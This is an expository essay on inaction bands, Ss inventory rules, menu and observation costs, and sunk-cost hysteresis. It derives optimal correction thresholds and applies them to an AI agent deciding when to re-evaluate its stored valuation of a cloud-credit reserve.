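# Inaction Bands as Triggers for Re-evaluation: Ss Rules, Menu Costs and Sunk-Cost Hysteresis

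## Inaction bands and stored valuations

An inaction band is a range of error that a decision-maker does best to leave uncorrected, because correcting it would cost more than tolerating it. Economists use the idea to explain why a shop orders stock in batches, why a firm keeps its price fixed for months while its costs change daily, and why a company keeps a loss-making plant open. The same reasoning fits a human or artificial agent that has learned that some means is useful and has stopped checking whether it still is. The questions are when the agent will check again and how wrong its valuation can be by then.

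### Why an agent stores a valuation

Most useful things have instrumental value, meaning they matter for what they help someone achieve. A full pantry, for example, lets a household make dinner when the shops are shut. To work out how much the pantry is worth, the household has to decide what it wants (hot meals, few shopping trips, little waste), guess how its weeks would go with a full pantry and with a bare one, and compare the two. This takes a fair amount of thought, and the household would have to repeat it for almost everything else in the house.

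A bounded agent, meaning one with limited time, information and computing power, cannot do this for every means on every occasion. Instead, it estimates once how much a means contributes to its ends, then reuses that estimate without recomputing it. The saved estimate is called a *stored valuation*, or cached value. A *fresh evaluation* recomputes the estimate from the agent's current ends and information, which uses some of the agent's limited resources. A stored valuation can become outdated when either ends or information change. If the household has moved next door to an all-night shop or lost interest in cooking, the pantry is now worth less than the household still assumes.

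The *gap* is the stored valuation minus what a fresh evaluation would return. When the gap is positive, the agent overrates the means. In pricing models, the gap is the current price minus the best price.

A firm that follows its own costs and sales may well know that its price is wrong before it acts. An agent with a stored valuation usually has to make a fresh evaluation to learn that there is a gap between the stored value and the current one. Changing course then takes further work, which may mean redoing every plan it built on the old value. In economics, an *observation cost* is a fixed cost of finding out how large the gap is, and a *menu cost* is a fixed cost of changing a price or other setting, whatever the size of the change. The term "menu cost" comes from restaurants having to reprint their menus when they change prices.

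### Bands, triggers and two kinds of rule

Suppose that a correction costs the same however large the error. Correcting a tiny error is then not worth the cost, because the agent gains almost nothing, but correcting a huge one plainly is. At some size in between, the agent is indifferent. There is one such limit for overrating and one for underrating, and the errors between them make up the inaction band. A short formula gives both limits from the costs and how fast the correct value moves.

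A *trigger* is the edge of the band, or any observable event that starts a fresh evaluation. An *Ss rule* is the policy of waiting until a variable reaches a limit and then resetting it to a chosen point.

Economists call rules of this kind *state-dependent* because action depends on the size of the gap. A household that buys milk when the carton is nearly empty follows one. Under a *time-dependent* rule, action comes when enough time has passed, as when a household has milk delivered every Tuesday, whatever is in the fridge. The main consequence of the choice, according to Gertler and Leahy (2006) in *A Phillips Curve with an Ss Foundation*, is that under state-dependent pricing the firms that change their prices are the ones farthest from their targets. Under time-dependent pricing they need not be, so a firm may review a price that was already fine while a much worse one elsewhere is left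 unchanged.

The two cases differ in their *adjustment hazard*, the probability per unit of time that an agent adjusts, given the size of its gap or the time since it last adjusted. The milk-buyer's hazard is zero while the carton is reasonably full and jumps when the milk runs low, whereas the hazard for the household with the standing order is zero until Tuesday.

Those who re-evaluate on a schedule usually do so because they can't see the gap. Alvarez, Lippi and Paciello (2010), in *Optimal price setting with observation and menu costs*, study a firm that may face a cost of observing its gap, a cost of changing its price, or both. If the firm sees its gap for free and pays only to change the price, its best policy is state-dependent. If it pays only to observe the gap, its best policy is to do so at equal intervals and correct the price every time. A firm that pays for both sets a date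 for its next observation and, on that date, changes the price only if the gap lies outside a band.

The kind of rule also determines whether there is a limit to how wrong a stored valuation can be by the time the agent re-evaluates it. If the agent watches the gap between the stored and correct values, and that gap moves smoothly, the error never goes past the edge of the band. An agent that re-evaluates by the clock can have a typical error but no maximum, because the correct value can move any distance between reviews.

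An agent can set a sensible rule without first working out the correct value, which is the work that storing a valuation is meant to save. The rule depends on how fast the correct value tends to move and on the costs of errors and corrections. The agent can have a fair idea of these while having no idea how far the stored value currently is from the correct one.

### Where the rules came from

*Economic theory and the world of practice*, a retrospective on the Ss model, traces the rule to an inventory problem that businesses and the military shared, which was how to balance the costs of ordering and of running out against the cost of holding too much. Arrow, Harris and Marschak worked on the problem for *Optimal Inventory Policy* (1951) at a logistics conference in the summer of 1950, held by the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the US military. In their model, handling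 an order costs a fixed amount K, whatever its size. Ordering continuously in small amounts would therefore be infinitely expensive, so orders have to come in lumps. When demand is constant and known, the best order size grows with the square root of K, so if K quadruples, orders double in size and come half as often.

Random demand calls for a rule with two numbers. While the stock stays above a reordering point s, the manager orders nothing. Once it falls to s or below, the manager orders enough to bring it back up to a maximum S. Arrow and colleagues showed how to choose s and S to minimise the expected losses from storage, ordering and running out, but they assumed that the rule should take this form. Herbert Scarf supplied the missing proof in 1960. According to *Optimality of (s, S) Policies in the Infinite Horizon Dynamic Inventory Problem*, he showed that a pair of critical numbers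 describes the best policy for each period if ordering costs a fixed sum plus a constant amount per unit and the other costs are convex. Convexity means roughly that each further unit of surplus or shortage adds at least as much cost as the last. A flat penalty for running out, which Arrow and colleagues used in their model of random demand, need not satisfy the convexity condition.

In their introduction, they also extend the concept of an inventory to reserves of manpower and stand-by devices, and they count hospitals and government offices among its users. A reserve that an agent keeps in case a job overruns fits well within this broader concept.

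During inflation, a firm's best price rises continuously, but firms hold their prices fixed and then raise them in jumps. Robert Barro added a fixed cost of changing prices to the theory of monopoly in 1972, and Eytan Sheshinski and Yoram Weiss applied the idea to steady inflation in 1977. Sheshinski, Tishler and Weiss (1981), in *Inflation, Costs of Adjustment, and the Amplitude of Real Price Changes*, restate the 1977 model before testing it. The firm sets its price relative to the general price level at a high value, S, lets inflation erode it to s, and then raises it back to S. Higher expected inflation raises S and lowers s. Price changes may become more or less frequent, because the band is wider but the relative price also crosses it faster.

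With perfectly steady inflation, the firm always takes the same time to cross the band, so it could follow the same policy by changing its price on a fixed schedule. State-dependent and time-dependent rules lead to different behavior only when the target moves unpredictably, as a means' value to an agent generally does.

The third body of work concerns investment under uncertainty. Dixit (1992), in *Investment and Hysteresis*, observes that firms wait to invest until the price of their product is well above long-run average cost, and that they stay in business for long periods while making operating losses. Ordinary investment theory predicts neither. The newer explanation compares the ability to wait to a financial option, which has value that the firm gives up when it acts. The argument depends largely on *sunk costs*, which a firm cannot recover by reversing the decision that incurred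 them. Sunk costs lead to *hysteresis*, the failure of an effect to reverse when its cause is reversed. For example, a high price draws a firm into a market, and the firm stays after the price falls back to where it started. In Dixit's 1989 model of entry and exit, the price that triggers entry differs from the price that triggers exit. An agent that has built something around a stored valuation is in much the same position as a firm that has already entered.

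### A reserve of cloud credits

An AI agent runs computing jobs for a user and pays for them with prepaid cloud credits. Early on, several jobs overran, and the agent used a reserve of credits to finish them. It concluded that a spare credit is worth having, saved an estimate of its value, and has kept the reserve topped up. Meanwhile, the provider has changed its prices, the jobs have changed in size, and the user may now want different things.

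Let the correct value of a credit, the number that a fresh evaluation would return, follow a *random walk*. Each day it moves up or down by a random amount that is independent of earlier moves, and it does not tend to return to any normal level. Its *volatility*, written σ, is the standard deviation of the random change over one unit of time, here 0.1 per square root of a day. Random moves partly cancel, so the typical distance from the starting value grows with the square root of time. It is typically about 0.1 after one day, 0.2 after four days and 1 after a hundred days.

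The best forecast of a random walk is its current value. A valuation that was right when the agent saved it therefore remains the agent's best guess until it gets news, and the agent can reasonably keep using it. But the likely size of the error grows over time. The example borrows its structure from the set-up of Alvarez and colleagues, in which the expected squared gap after t days is today's squared gap plus σ²t. For the credits, the expected squared gap rises by 0.01 each day.

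Errors must also cause a loss. Let a gap of size z cause a loss of z² per day, which economists call a *quadratic loss*. Doubling the gap quadruples the loss, whichever direction the error runs. An agent that overrates credits hoards money it could have spent on jobs, and one that underrates them runs short. The usual defence of the square is that payoffs are flat near the best choice, like the ground near the top of a rounded hill, so a small step away loses almost nothing and each further step loses more than the last.

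More generally, the loss is B × z², where B measures how steeply the loss rises with the gap z. Alvarez and colleagues derive B for a firm whose sales fall by η per cent when its price rises by one per cent. B is η(η − 1)/2 when losses are measured as a share of profit. If η is 4, B is 6, so a price 1 per cent off target reduces profit by 0.06 per cent, and a price 10 per cent off reduces it by about 6 per cent.

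For the credits B is 1, and each costly step, whether looking or changing, costs 0.01. One step therefore costs as much as living with a gap of 0.1 for a day, or with a gap of 0.05 for four days. These are all the numbers that the later calculations need:

| Input | Symbol | Value for the cloud credits |
|---|---|---|
| How the correct value moves | σ | 0.1 per square root of a day, no drift |
| What an error costs | B | 1, so a gap z costs z² per day |
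| What looking costs (observation cost) | φ | 0.01 per fresh evaluation |
| What changing costs (menu cost) | ψ | 0.01 per change |

The units of cost are arbitrary. In the model of Alvarez and colleagues, when the target has no drift, the agent's rule depends only on σ² and the ratio of each cost to B, so doubling the costs of both errors and corrections would leave the rule unchanged.

In real cases, the correct value may drift in a known direction, and the agent should then allow for the drift when it stores a new valuation. A firm facing inflation sets its new price above the current best one, and by the same logic an agent that expected credits to lose value steadily would store a valuation slightly below today's. The rate of drift can also change. Ahlin (2001), in *Optimal Pricing Under Stochastic Inflation*, solves for the best pricing policy of a firm whose inflation rate switches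 at random between zero and a positive rate, and finds that the firm needs a separate band for each state, with the zero-inflation band inside the other. An agent that worked out its band in one period may be using the wrong band in the next.

The cost of an error is probably the hardest of the four to estimate. Arrow and colleagues had the same trouble with the penalty for running out of stock, and suggest checking a guess against the behaviour it implies. If demand is roughly normally distributed, a penalty 100 times the cost of buying and storing one more unit implies accepting a 0.3 per cent chance of running out, while a penalty 10 times that cost implies accepting about 5 per cent. A manager who finds the 5 per cent alarming has set the penalty too low. The same check would work for cloud credits, and it might reveal a weakness in the quadratic loss. Running out in the middle of a job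 looks more like a flat penalty than a smoothly rising one, so the quadratic loss describes mild misjudgements better than it describes that kind of failure.

Looking takes an AI planning system computation and time. Changing may cost nothing if the agent only overwrites a number, or a good deal if it has to sell credits at a discount and reschedule jobs. If both steps were free, there would be no band, and the agent would track the correct value continuously. In the simplest case with a band, looking is free and changing is costly. The agent always sees how far off its valuation is, and incurs a cost of 0.01 only when it makes a change.

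## Computing the band when the error is visible

An agent that always sees the gap must decide in advance how large a gap to tolerate and where to set the stored valuation when it makes a change. If the correct value has no drift, it is as likely to rise as to fall, so the agent does best to reset the gap to zero and to tolerate overrating and underrating equally. The policy then depends on a single number, b. The agent leaves the valuation alone while the gap lies between −b and b. When the gap reaches either edge, the agent incurs ψ to correct the valuation, which returns the gap to zero.

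A larger b means fewer corrections but larger errors. The best b minimizes the long-run average cost per day of corrections and errors combined. To find it, we need the average length of a cycle, which runs from one correction to the next, and the average loss from errors during a cycle.

### Deriving the formula

Suppose the correct value moves up or down with equal probability in tiny steps of size e. A gap of z then becomes either z + e or z − e. The average of the two squares is z² + e², so each step adds e² to the squared gap on average, whatever the size of the gap. Over a day these additions total σ². A cycle starts with a squared gap of zero and ends when the squared gap reaches b², so it lasts b²/σ² days on average.

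The expected loss can be found in much the same way, using fourth powers. The average of (z + e)⁴ and (z − e)⁴ is z⁴ + 6z²e² + e⁴, and the last term is negligible when the steps are tiny. The fourth power of the gap therefore grows by 6σ²z² a day on average. Over a cycle it rises from zero to b⁴, so the sum of z² over the cycle averages b⁴/(6σ²). Since the daily loss is Bz², the expected loss per cycle is Bb⁴/(6σ²).

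Each cycle also costs ψ for the correction that ends it. Adding the two costs and dividing by the length of the cycle gives:

average cost per day = σ²ψ/b² + Bb²/6

The first term is what the agent spends on corrections, and it falls as the band widens. The second is what the agent loses through errors, and it rises. Multiplied together, the two terms always give σ²ψB/6, whatever b is, and two positive numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are equal. Setting them equal gives b⁴ = 6σ²ψ/B, or:

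b = (6σ²ψ/B)^(1/4)

At the best band, then, the agent loses exactly as much to errors as it spends on correcting them.

The formula is exact for an agent that weights future and present costs equally. Alvarez and colleagues derive it as an approximation for a firm that discounts the future slightly and has a small menu cost, and they describe it as very accurate over a large range of menu costs. They trace the result to Dixit's *Analytical Approximations in Models of Hysteresis* (1991), which reached it by a different argument.

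### The cloud credits again

For the agent with the reserve of credits, σ is 0.1, ψ is 0.01 and B is 1, so b is the fourth root of 0.0006, or about 0.157. The agent should change its valuation of a credit only when the valuation is 0.157 too high or too low. The error takes an average of b²/σ² days to reach that size, or about 2.45 days.

The gap is usually much smaller than b, because every cycle starts from zero. The share of time it spends at each value falls in a straight line from a peak at zero to nothing at ±b. The average size of the gap, ignoring its sign, is b/3, or about 0.052. The root-mean-square gap, which gives more weight to large errors, is b/√6, or about 0.064. The size of the gap is less than b/2 three-quarters of the time.

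Cycle lengths vary a good deal around their average. Just after a correction, the adjustment hazard is zero because the gap needs time to reach an edge. Alvarez and colleagues show that the hazard then rises and levels off at π²σ²/(8b²), where π is 3.14. For the credits, this is about 0.5 per day, and the hazard gets close to it within a day and a quarter. After that, if an observer knows only when the agent last changed its valuation, any further time that passes does little to help predict the next change. About one valuation in twenty lasts less than half a day, and about one in ten lasts more than five days. An old valuation may have stayed the same just because the correct value has not moved far.

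The total cost is about 0.0082 a day, half from corrections and half from errors. Setting the band slightly too wide or too narrow raises the total only a little. A band 10 per cent too wide raises it by about 2 per cent, and a band twice the optimal width roughly doubles it. Because b depends on the fourth root of B, the total is also not very sensitive to the agent's estimate of the stakes. Misjudging B by a factor of two raises the total by about 6 per cent. Misjudging it by a factor of ten raises the total by about 74 per cent, which is no longer trivial but is modest for so large a mistake.

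In a numerical illustration of a firm's pricing, Alvarez and colleagues take a standard deviation of 0.2 a year for the firm's costs and set B at 20, which they associate with a markup of about 15 per cent. They set the menu cost at 0.03, or 3 per cent of a year's profit. With these numbers, the same formula gives a b of about 0.138. A firm that could see its gap for free would therefore let its price drift roughly 14 per cent from the best one before changing it, which would happen about twice a year. It would spend about 6 per cent of its annual profit on changing prices and lose about as much again by charging the wrong prices. A menu cost of 3 per cent may well be too high for most firms, but a tenth of that would still give a band of nearly 8 per cent and between six and seven changes a year.

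### Value matching and smooth pasting

The shortcut through average costs works because the credits problem is symmetrical. Economists have a more general method, which starts from V(z), the total cost an agent can expect from now on if its gap is z and it follows the best policy. V(z) is lowest when the gap is zero and rises on either side.

*Value matching* is a condition on the level of V at the edge of the band, b. An agent there can pay ψ and reset its gap to zero, which gives an expected future cost of V(0) + ψ. If waiting had a lower expected cost, the agent should not act yet, and if it had a higher one, the agent should have acted already. The two costs must therefore be equal at the edge, so V(b) = V(0) + ψ.

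Value matching holds for any band an agent commits to, even a bad one, because an agent that always corrects at b always faces an expected cost of V(0) + ψ there. The best band must also satisfy a second condition, *smooth pasting*, which requires V to be flat at b. If V were still rising at b, the agent could wait for one more tiny step. An inward step would lower its expected cost, and after an outward step it could still correct for the same ψ. Waiting would have almost no downside, so the edge must be too close to zero. If V were falling at b, the agent would have passed through gaps where correcting was already cheaper, so the edge must be too far out.

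The claim of "almost no downside" depends on how a random walk moves. Over a short time t, the walk typically moves a distance proportional to the square root of t, while leaving the error in place causes a loss proportional to t. When t is small enough, the square root is far larger than t, so the possible gain outweighs the loss. The argument also requires the agent to see every step. If looking has a cost, V can have a kink at the edge.

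For the credits, the two conditions give the same answer as before. Write c for the average cost per day. Inside the band:

V(z) − V(0) = (cz² − Bz⁴/6)/σ²

The curve is convex near zero and concave towards the edges. Setting its slope to zero at b gives c = Bb²/3, the total cost found above. Value matching then gives Bb⁴/(6σ²) = ψ, and solving for b gives the fourth-root formula.

### What the fourth root implies

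In a band of width b, the squared error can reach b², and the time the gap takes to reach the edge is also proportional to b². The damage done in one cycle is therefore proportional to b⁴, and the agent should set b so that this damage equals the cost of a correction. Because the damage shrinks so fast as the band narrows, even a very small correction cost justifies waiting until the gap is noticeable.

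| Change to the cloud-credit example | Edge of the band | Average time between corrections |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.157 | 2.45 days |
| Corrections 10,000 times cheaper | 0.0157 | 35 minutes |
| Volatility twice as high | 0.221 | 1.2 days |
| Stakes (B) 16 times higher | 0.078 | 15 hours |

Cutting the cost of a correction by a factor of 10,000 narrows the band only tenfold. The agent corrects its valuation about forty times a day instead of every two or three days, but it still tolerates a visible error. A hundredfold reduction in the cost of computation would improve accuracy only about threefold.

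Higher volatility makes the agent tolerate larger errors but also correct them more often. If σ doubles, the band widens by a factor of 1.41, because a narrower band would trigger too many corrections, but the gap still crosses the wider band in half the time. Frequent corrections are therefore a poor sign of accuracy, since the agent that corrects more often may have larger errors because its environment is more volatile.

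The stakes matter less than they would in an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits. If an error of a given size in valuing a credit costs an agent 16 times as much, the agent should tolerate errors only half as large. It will then correct four times as often, and its total cost per day will rise fourfold.

### Why continuing uncertainty matters so much

In 1985, George Akerlof and Janet Yellen argued that nearly rational firms might keep their prices fixed after a shock, since a slightly wrong price costs a firm very little. That year, Gregory Mankiw argued that a small menu cost would make fully rational firms do the same. Dixit compares his menu-cost model with these two accounts and concludes that hysteresis in his model is "two orders of magnitude larger".

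The phrase makes more sense as a statement about powers of the gap than as a factor of a hundred. Suppose the correct value has moved once, and the error will last for one day if the agent ignores it, with no further consequences. The agent should pay ψ if the day's loss, Bz², is greater, so it ignores any gap smaller than the square root of ψ/B. In this one-off choice, the cost that justifies inaction is proportional to the square of the gap. In Dixit's model, where the correct value never stops moving, that cost is proportional to the fourth power, two orders higher, so a menu cost too small to matter in the one-off choice can still produce a sizeable band.

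The one-off calculation underestimates inaction by a larger factor as the cost of a change falls. At a cost of 0.01, the one-off chooser ignores credit gaps of up to 0.1, while the agent facing continuing uncertainty ignores gaps of up to 0.157. At a cost of one millionth, the limits are 0.001 and about 0.016. At one ten-billionth, they are 0.00001 and about 0.0016, a ratio of more than 150.

The difference arises because a correction does not last when the correct value keeps moving. In the one-off choice, the agent incurs ψ once and is rid of the error for the whole day, however small the error was. When the correct value moves, the agent incurs ψ again each time the gap returns to the edge of the band. With a narrow band this happens very soon, within seconds if the agent corrects gaps of 0.001.

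An agent that acts early also gives up a chance to save the cost of a correction, since a gap at the edge of the band is as likely to shrink as to grow. *Options, Inaction, and Uncertainty* (Bertola, 2009) describes the best policy as one that aims to avoid regret. Some uncertainty resolves while the agent waits, and the more uncertain the future is, the more the agent can learn by waiting before it commits to a cost it can't recover.

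Within the band, a temporary change can have a lasting effect, which Dixit calls hysteresis. Suppose a credit is worth 1.00 and the agent has valued it correctly. The correct value falls to 0.843, and the agent lowers its valuation to match. The correct value then recovers to 0.99. The gap is now −0.147, which is inside the band, so the agent does nothing. The fall has almost entirely reversed, yet the agent still values credits at 0.843 and is probably keeping too few of them.

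### Steady drift

Now suppose the correct value moves at a constant, known rate μ, with no random movement. If credits lose value steadily, the gap rises in a straight line while the agent leaves its valuation alone. The agent should therefore store a value far enough below the current one that the stored value is too low for the first half of the cycle and too high for the second.

Let τ be the length of the cycle. The gap runs from −μτ/2 to μτ/2, and its average square over that range is μ²τ²/12. The average cost per day is therefore ψ/τ + Bμ²τ²/12, which is lowest when:

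τ = (6ψ/(Bμ²))^(1/3)

Alvarez and colleagues find the same cube root in the limit where the noise in a firm's target disappears. They also find that, in this limit, the firm sets its new price above the current best price by half of one cycle's inflation.

If credits lose 0.05 a day, the interval between corrections is about 2.9 days. At each correction the agent stores a value 0.072 below the correct one, and it corrects it again when the stored value is 0.072 too high. This band is less than half as wide as the band for random movement, although corrections are about equally frequent in both cases.

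The agent should also tolerate a larger loss, relative to its average cost, when the error moves randomly than when it drifts steadily. Under steady drift, the agent acts as soon as its current loss per day reaches the long-run average cost per day. This happens at a gap of 0.072, where both are 0.0052. The gap is certain to widen, so the agent gains nothing by waiting longer. Under random movement, the agent waits until the current loss is three times the long-run average cost, 0.0245 a day against 0.0082, because the error may shrink without any correction.

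Most real values both drift and fluctuate. A small drift barely alters the width of the band, because an upward drift and an equal downward drift must have the same effect on it. Drift starts to matter when it would carry the gap about as far as the edge during an average cycle, which is around 0.06 a day for the credits. The reset point is more sensitive to drift. According to Alvarez and colleagues, a firm facing both inflation and random shocks should set its price above the current best one by about the inflation expected over half the time to the next change.

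Faster drift widens the range of errors but usually shortens the interval between changes. With a quadratic loss, doubling the drift widens the range by a factor of 1.26 and shortens the interval by a factor of 1.59. With some other loss functions, the range widens so much that changes become rarer. In Munakata (2026), *A tractable menu cost model with an aggregate markup drift*, which models a whole economy with moderate inflation, prices change more often when inflation is higher.

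An agent may also be able to remove the drift by storing "a credit is worth 1.00 today and loses 0.05 a day" instead of "a credit is worth 1.00". If following this schedule requires no replanning, only random movement creates errors, and the fourth-root formula applies again. If each step down the schedule means redoing plans, the agent incurs ψ each time, and the schedule may be worse than a fixed number.

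### Sudden jumps

All of this assumes that the correct value moves smoothly, which keeps the error within the band and makes every correction the same size. Neither holds if the value jumps. If the cloud provider halves its prices overnight, the value of a credit that was worth 1.00 may be quite different, and the gap may go from 0.05 to 0.5, well past the band's edge at 0.157.

When looking is free, such an error does little harm, even if it is very large, because the agent sees it and corrects it at once. But jumps can push the error in an agent's valuation above b.

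Jumps can also change the band itself. Suppose that the correct value is constant except for a large jump about once every hundred days, and that the jumps have a standard deviation of 1. Its volatility is still 0.1 per square root of a day. The next jump will almost certainly force a correction whatever the agent does now, so a correction today is useful only until then. If jumps arrive at a rate of λ per day, leaving a gap of z uncorrected causes an average loss of Bz²/λ before the next one. The agent should correct the gap if this loss is more than ψ, so the edge of the band is the square root of λψ/B, which is 0.01 for these numbers.

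So two values with the same volatility can need bands of 0.157 and 0.01. The second band follows the square-root rule of the one-off choice, because a correction now lasts a long time regardless of the band's width. In this second case, the agent incurs the cost of 0.01 about once every hundred days, and its average cost is roughly an eightieth of what it would be if the value moved smoothly. To choose the right band, an agent therefore needs to know whether the correct value moves smoothly or in jumps, as well as σ.

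A different kind of sudden event can take away the chance to act. In Bertola's example, someone passes a wild mushroom on the way to work. Waiting lets it grow, but somebody else may pick it first. He applies the same reasoning to an investment that costs 3 and would now yield 0.10 a year, with the yield growing 2 per cent a year and a discount rate of 5 per cent. A firm that is sure to keep the opportunity should wait until the yield reaches 0.15, which takes about twenty years. If the opportunity has a 5 per cent chance of disappearing each year, his formula gives a trigger of about 0.11, which the yield reaches in about six years.

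This extra uncertainty makes the firm act sooner, whereas more volatility in a smoothly moving yield would make it wait longer. Bertola warns that models with continuous random movement can hide this difference, because in them uncertainty always delays action. The fourth-root formula has the same limitation, since it assumes the agent can make the same correction tomorrow for the same price. An agent that overrates its credits and can sell them back only while the provider's offer lasts should not wait until it reaches the usual edge of the band.

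### Other costs of changing

The band also depends on how the adjustment cost varies with the size of the change. If the cost rises smoothly from zero instead of being fixed, for instance with the square of the change, a very small change costs almost nothing. Bertola notes that the best policy is then to adjust continuously and vary the amount. The stored valuation would keep moving but lag behind the correct value, and the agent would have no trigger for re-evaluation.

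The direction of a change depends much less on the cost. Dekel, Quah and Sinander (2024), in *Comparative statics with adjustment costs and the le Chatelier principle*, study an agent whose circumstances change to make it prefer a higher level of some action. They prove that the agent's best choice does not fall even with adjustment costs, as long as adjusting costs more than not adjusting and the agent's preferences meet some standard conditions. The curvature of the cost affects only how fast the agent adjusts. They also find that the response grows with time, so an early reaction usually understates the final one.

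Their exception is a firm that can swap menus among its shops for free but has to pay to print new ones. The firm may lower one shop's price merely because a menu with a lower price is already available. An agent that can move its reserves freely between jobs, but must use resources to revalue them, could do something similar.

If we guess the cost function wrong, our estimate of when the agent revalues the credits will therefore suffer more than our estimate of the direction of the change. If the credits become less useful and stay that way, the agent will eventually value them less, whether in one step or many.

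### When conditions change

A single band is enough only if the future always looks the same from the agent's point of view. A random walk with constant volatility meets this condition, because the next move does not depend on the earlier ones. Inflation generally does not, because high inflation this month makes high inflation next month more likely.

Sheshinski and Weiss (1983) studied a firm's pricing when inflation switches at random between zero and a positive rate. They concluded that the firm should use the same band in both regimes, equal to the one it would choose under steady inflation somewhat above the average. *Menu Costs and Markov Inflation* (Ahlin and Shintani, 2006) shows that this is wrong, because the solution overlooked the firm's option to change its price at the moment inflation stops. A 1993 reprint of the original paper had already included a note acknowledging a possible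 error and suggesting that the firm might need two bands.

The corrected solution has the two bands Ahlin found, a wide one for inflation and a narrower one for zero inflation. While inflation continues, a firm whose relative price has fallen close to the lower edge of the wide band waits, because inflation would soon erode any increase. When inflation stops, a new price will stay close to the firm's preferred level for longer, so the increase is worth its cost and the firm raises its price at once. If the regimes last long enough, a firm near the upper edge may also cut its price. When inflation returns, the band widens again, and for a while no firm changes its price.

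The reset point also moves with inflation. In Ahlin and Shintani's model, the firm sets its price slightly above the current best price even during zero inflation, because it expects inflation to come back. During inflation, it sets its price higher still.

The distance between the two bands depends on how long each regime lasts. If the economy switches between regimes quickly, the firm can roughly plan for average inflation, and the bands nearly coincide. As the regimes lengthen, each band approaches the one the firm would use if the current regime were permanent.

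The same logic should apply when the value of a credit alternates between calm and turbulent periods. Suppose that σ is 0.1 for some months and then 0.2 for some months. If the agent treats each period as permanent, the band is 0.157 in the calm period and 0.221 in the turbulent one. An agent with a gap of 0.2 should therefore leave it alone while the market is turbulent and correct it on the day the market settles. The gap is the same size that day, but the correction will now last longer.

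If the agent ignored the regimes and used one band based on the average variance, that band would be about 0.197, which is a quarter too wide for the calm months and a tenth too narrow for the turbulent ones. If the two regimes are equally common and switches are rare, this raises the agent's total cost by only about 5 per cent. But anyone who used the single band to predict when an agent with a separate band for each regime will act would be wrong in both regimes.

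## Computing the error when looking is costly

The visible-error formula applies to an agent that always sees its gap, which an agent with a stored valuation rarely does. If it knew the gap, it could subtract it from the stored valuation to get the fresh one, without re-evaluating. For example, if the agent with the cloud credits values a credit at 1.00 and knows that this is 0.157 too high, it already knows that a credit is worth 0.843.

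Computing the error takes effort, which is the main difficulty in comparing stored valuations with sticky prices, and economists have the same concern about their own models. Woodford (2008), in *Information-Constrained State-Dependent Pricing*, objects that menu-cost models assume firms know their markets perfectly. A firm in such a model constantly recalculates its best price and the gain from switching to it, and saves only on changing the price. Woodford doubts that real firms work like this, and cites a study of one company by Zbaracki and colleagues (2004), in which the time managers spent reviewing prices was worth seven times the physical cost of changing them.

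The visible-error band is still useful as a best case. An agent that sees its gap can do at least as well as one that doesn't, because it can ignore what it sees and follow the same policy. So if every correction costs 0.01, no agent can manage the credits for less than the 0.0082 a day found earlier. But the error of an agent that can't see its gap can exceed 0.157, the edge of the band, because the agent doesn't know when it gets there.

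Such an agent needs a trigger that it can observe without doing the fresh evaluation. The trigger can be the date or an easily observed signal that tends to go with a large gap. For example, a household can notice that the tins at the back of the pantry are two years old without working out what the pantry is worth. The date is the easier trigger to analyse.

### Reviewing by the clock

Suppose looking costs φ and changing the stored value costs nothing. At each review the agent pays φ, learns the correct value and stores it, which returns the gap to zero. It learns nothing more until the next review. The agent is in the same position just after every review, so it should always wait the same time, τ, before the next one.

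The expected squared gap rises in a straight line from zero to σ²τ between reviews, and its average is σ²τ/2. This gives:

average cost per day = φ/τ + Bσ²τ/2

As with the visible error, the two terms have a fixed product, so their sum is smallest when they are equal:

τ = √(2φ/(Bσ²))

Ricardo Caballero (1989) and Ricardo Reis (2006) developed the theory of firms that observe their markets at intervals. *Monetary Shocks in Models with Inattentive Producers* (Alvarez, Lippi and Paciello, 2014) cites both as cases in which the intervals are constant but long. Reis derived an approximate square-root formula, and Alvarez and colleagues derive the version above for a firm that does not discount the future.

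For the credits, τ is √2, or about 1.41, days. The agent spends 0.0071 a day on looking and loses the same amount to errors. Its total cost of 0.0141 a day is 73 per cent higher than that of an agent that sees its gap and pays the same 0.01 for each correction.

The gap at a review is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ√τ, or 0.119, so its size has no upper limit. The average size is about 0.095. At nearly one review in five, the gap is larger than 0.157 in size, which an agent who could see it would never have allowed. It exceeds 0.233 at about 5 per cent of reviews. With about 260 reviews a year, the agent should expect a gap above 0.34 about once a year and one above 0.42 about once in ten years.

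Cheaper computation shrinks the gap about as slowly as before. If the cost of looking falls by a factor of 10,000, the agent should review every 20 minutes, but the typical gap at a review falls only to a tenth of its previous size. Bad estimates also do about as little harm as before. An agent that underestimates the stakes by a factor of four waits twice as long as it should between reviews, which raises its total cost by 25 per cent.

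The clock formula gives the same review interval whether the correct value moves smoothly or in jumps, because it depends only on the growth of the expected squared gap, which is σ² a day in both cases. Suppose the value is constant except for a large jump about once every hundred days, as in the earlier example. An agent that saw the jumps would spend about 0.0001 a day on correcting them. An agent that reviews by the clock should still review every 1.41 days, at a total cost of 0.0141 a day, about 140 times as much. There is no error to correct at almost 99 per cent of its reviews, and usually a very large one at the rest. Nearly all of the cost comes from not knowing when the jumps happen, so even a crude alert would be very valuable.

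### How much a threshold saves

Suppose the timed and threshold rules each lead to one correction every T days on average. Under the timed rule, the mean squared error is σ²T/2. Under the threshold rule, the edge of the band must be at σ√T for the gap to take T days on average to reach it. The mean squared error is a sixth of the squared edge, or σ²T/6, which is a third of the error under the timed rule. An agent using the timed rule would have to review three times as often to match the threshold rule's accuracy, because some of its reviews happen when the gap is still small.

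Engineers face the same choice when they decide how often a controller should read its sensors. *Comparison of Periodic and Event Based Sampling for First-Order Stochastic Systems* (Åström and Bernhardsson, 1999) calls reading a signal at equal intervals Riemann sampling and reading it when it passes a limit Lebesgue sampling. The names come from the Riemann integral, which divides up the horizontal axis, and the Lebesgue integral, which divides up the vertical axis. In the simplest case, a controller tries to keep a quantity close to zero while random disturbances move it as a random walk. Under Lebesgue sampling, the controller waits until the quantity reaches a limit and then returns it to zero with a single impulse.

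Their formulas for the average interval and the mean squared error under a threshold match the ones for the credits. Conventional periodic control has 4.7 times the error of threshold control at the same average rate. Part of the difference arises because the threshold controller acts by impulse, while the conventional one applies a steady push until its next reading. The ratio falls to 3 when both controllers can use impulses, and this is the relevant figure for a stored valuation because the agent can overwrite a number at once.

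Åström and Bernhardsson also study quantities that tend to move further from zero once they leave it. A threshold has a larger advantage for these quantities, especially when readings are far apart. A stored valuation might behave this way if acting on it increased its error. For example, an agent that overrates credits might sign contracts that make credits less useful to it.

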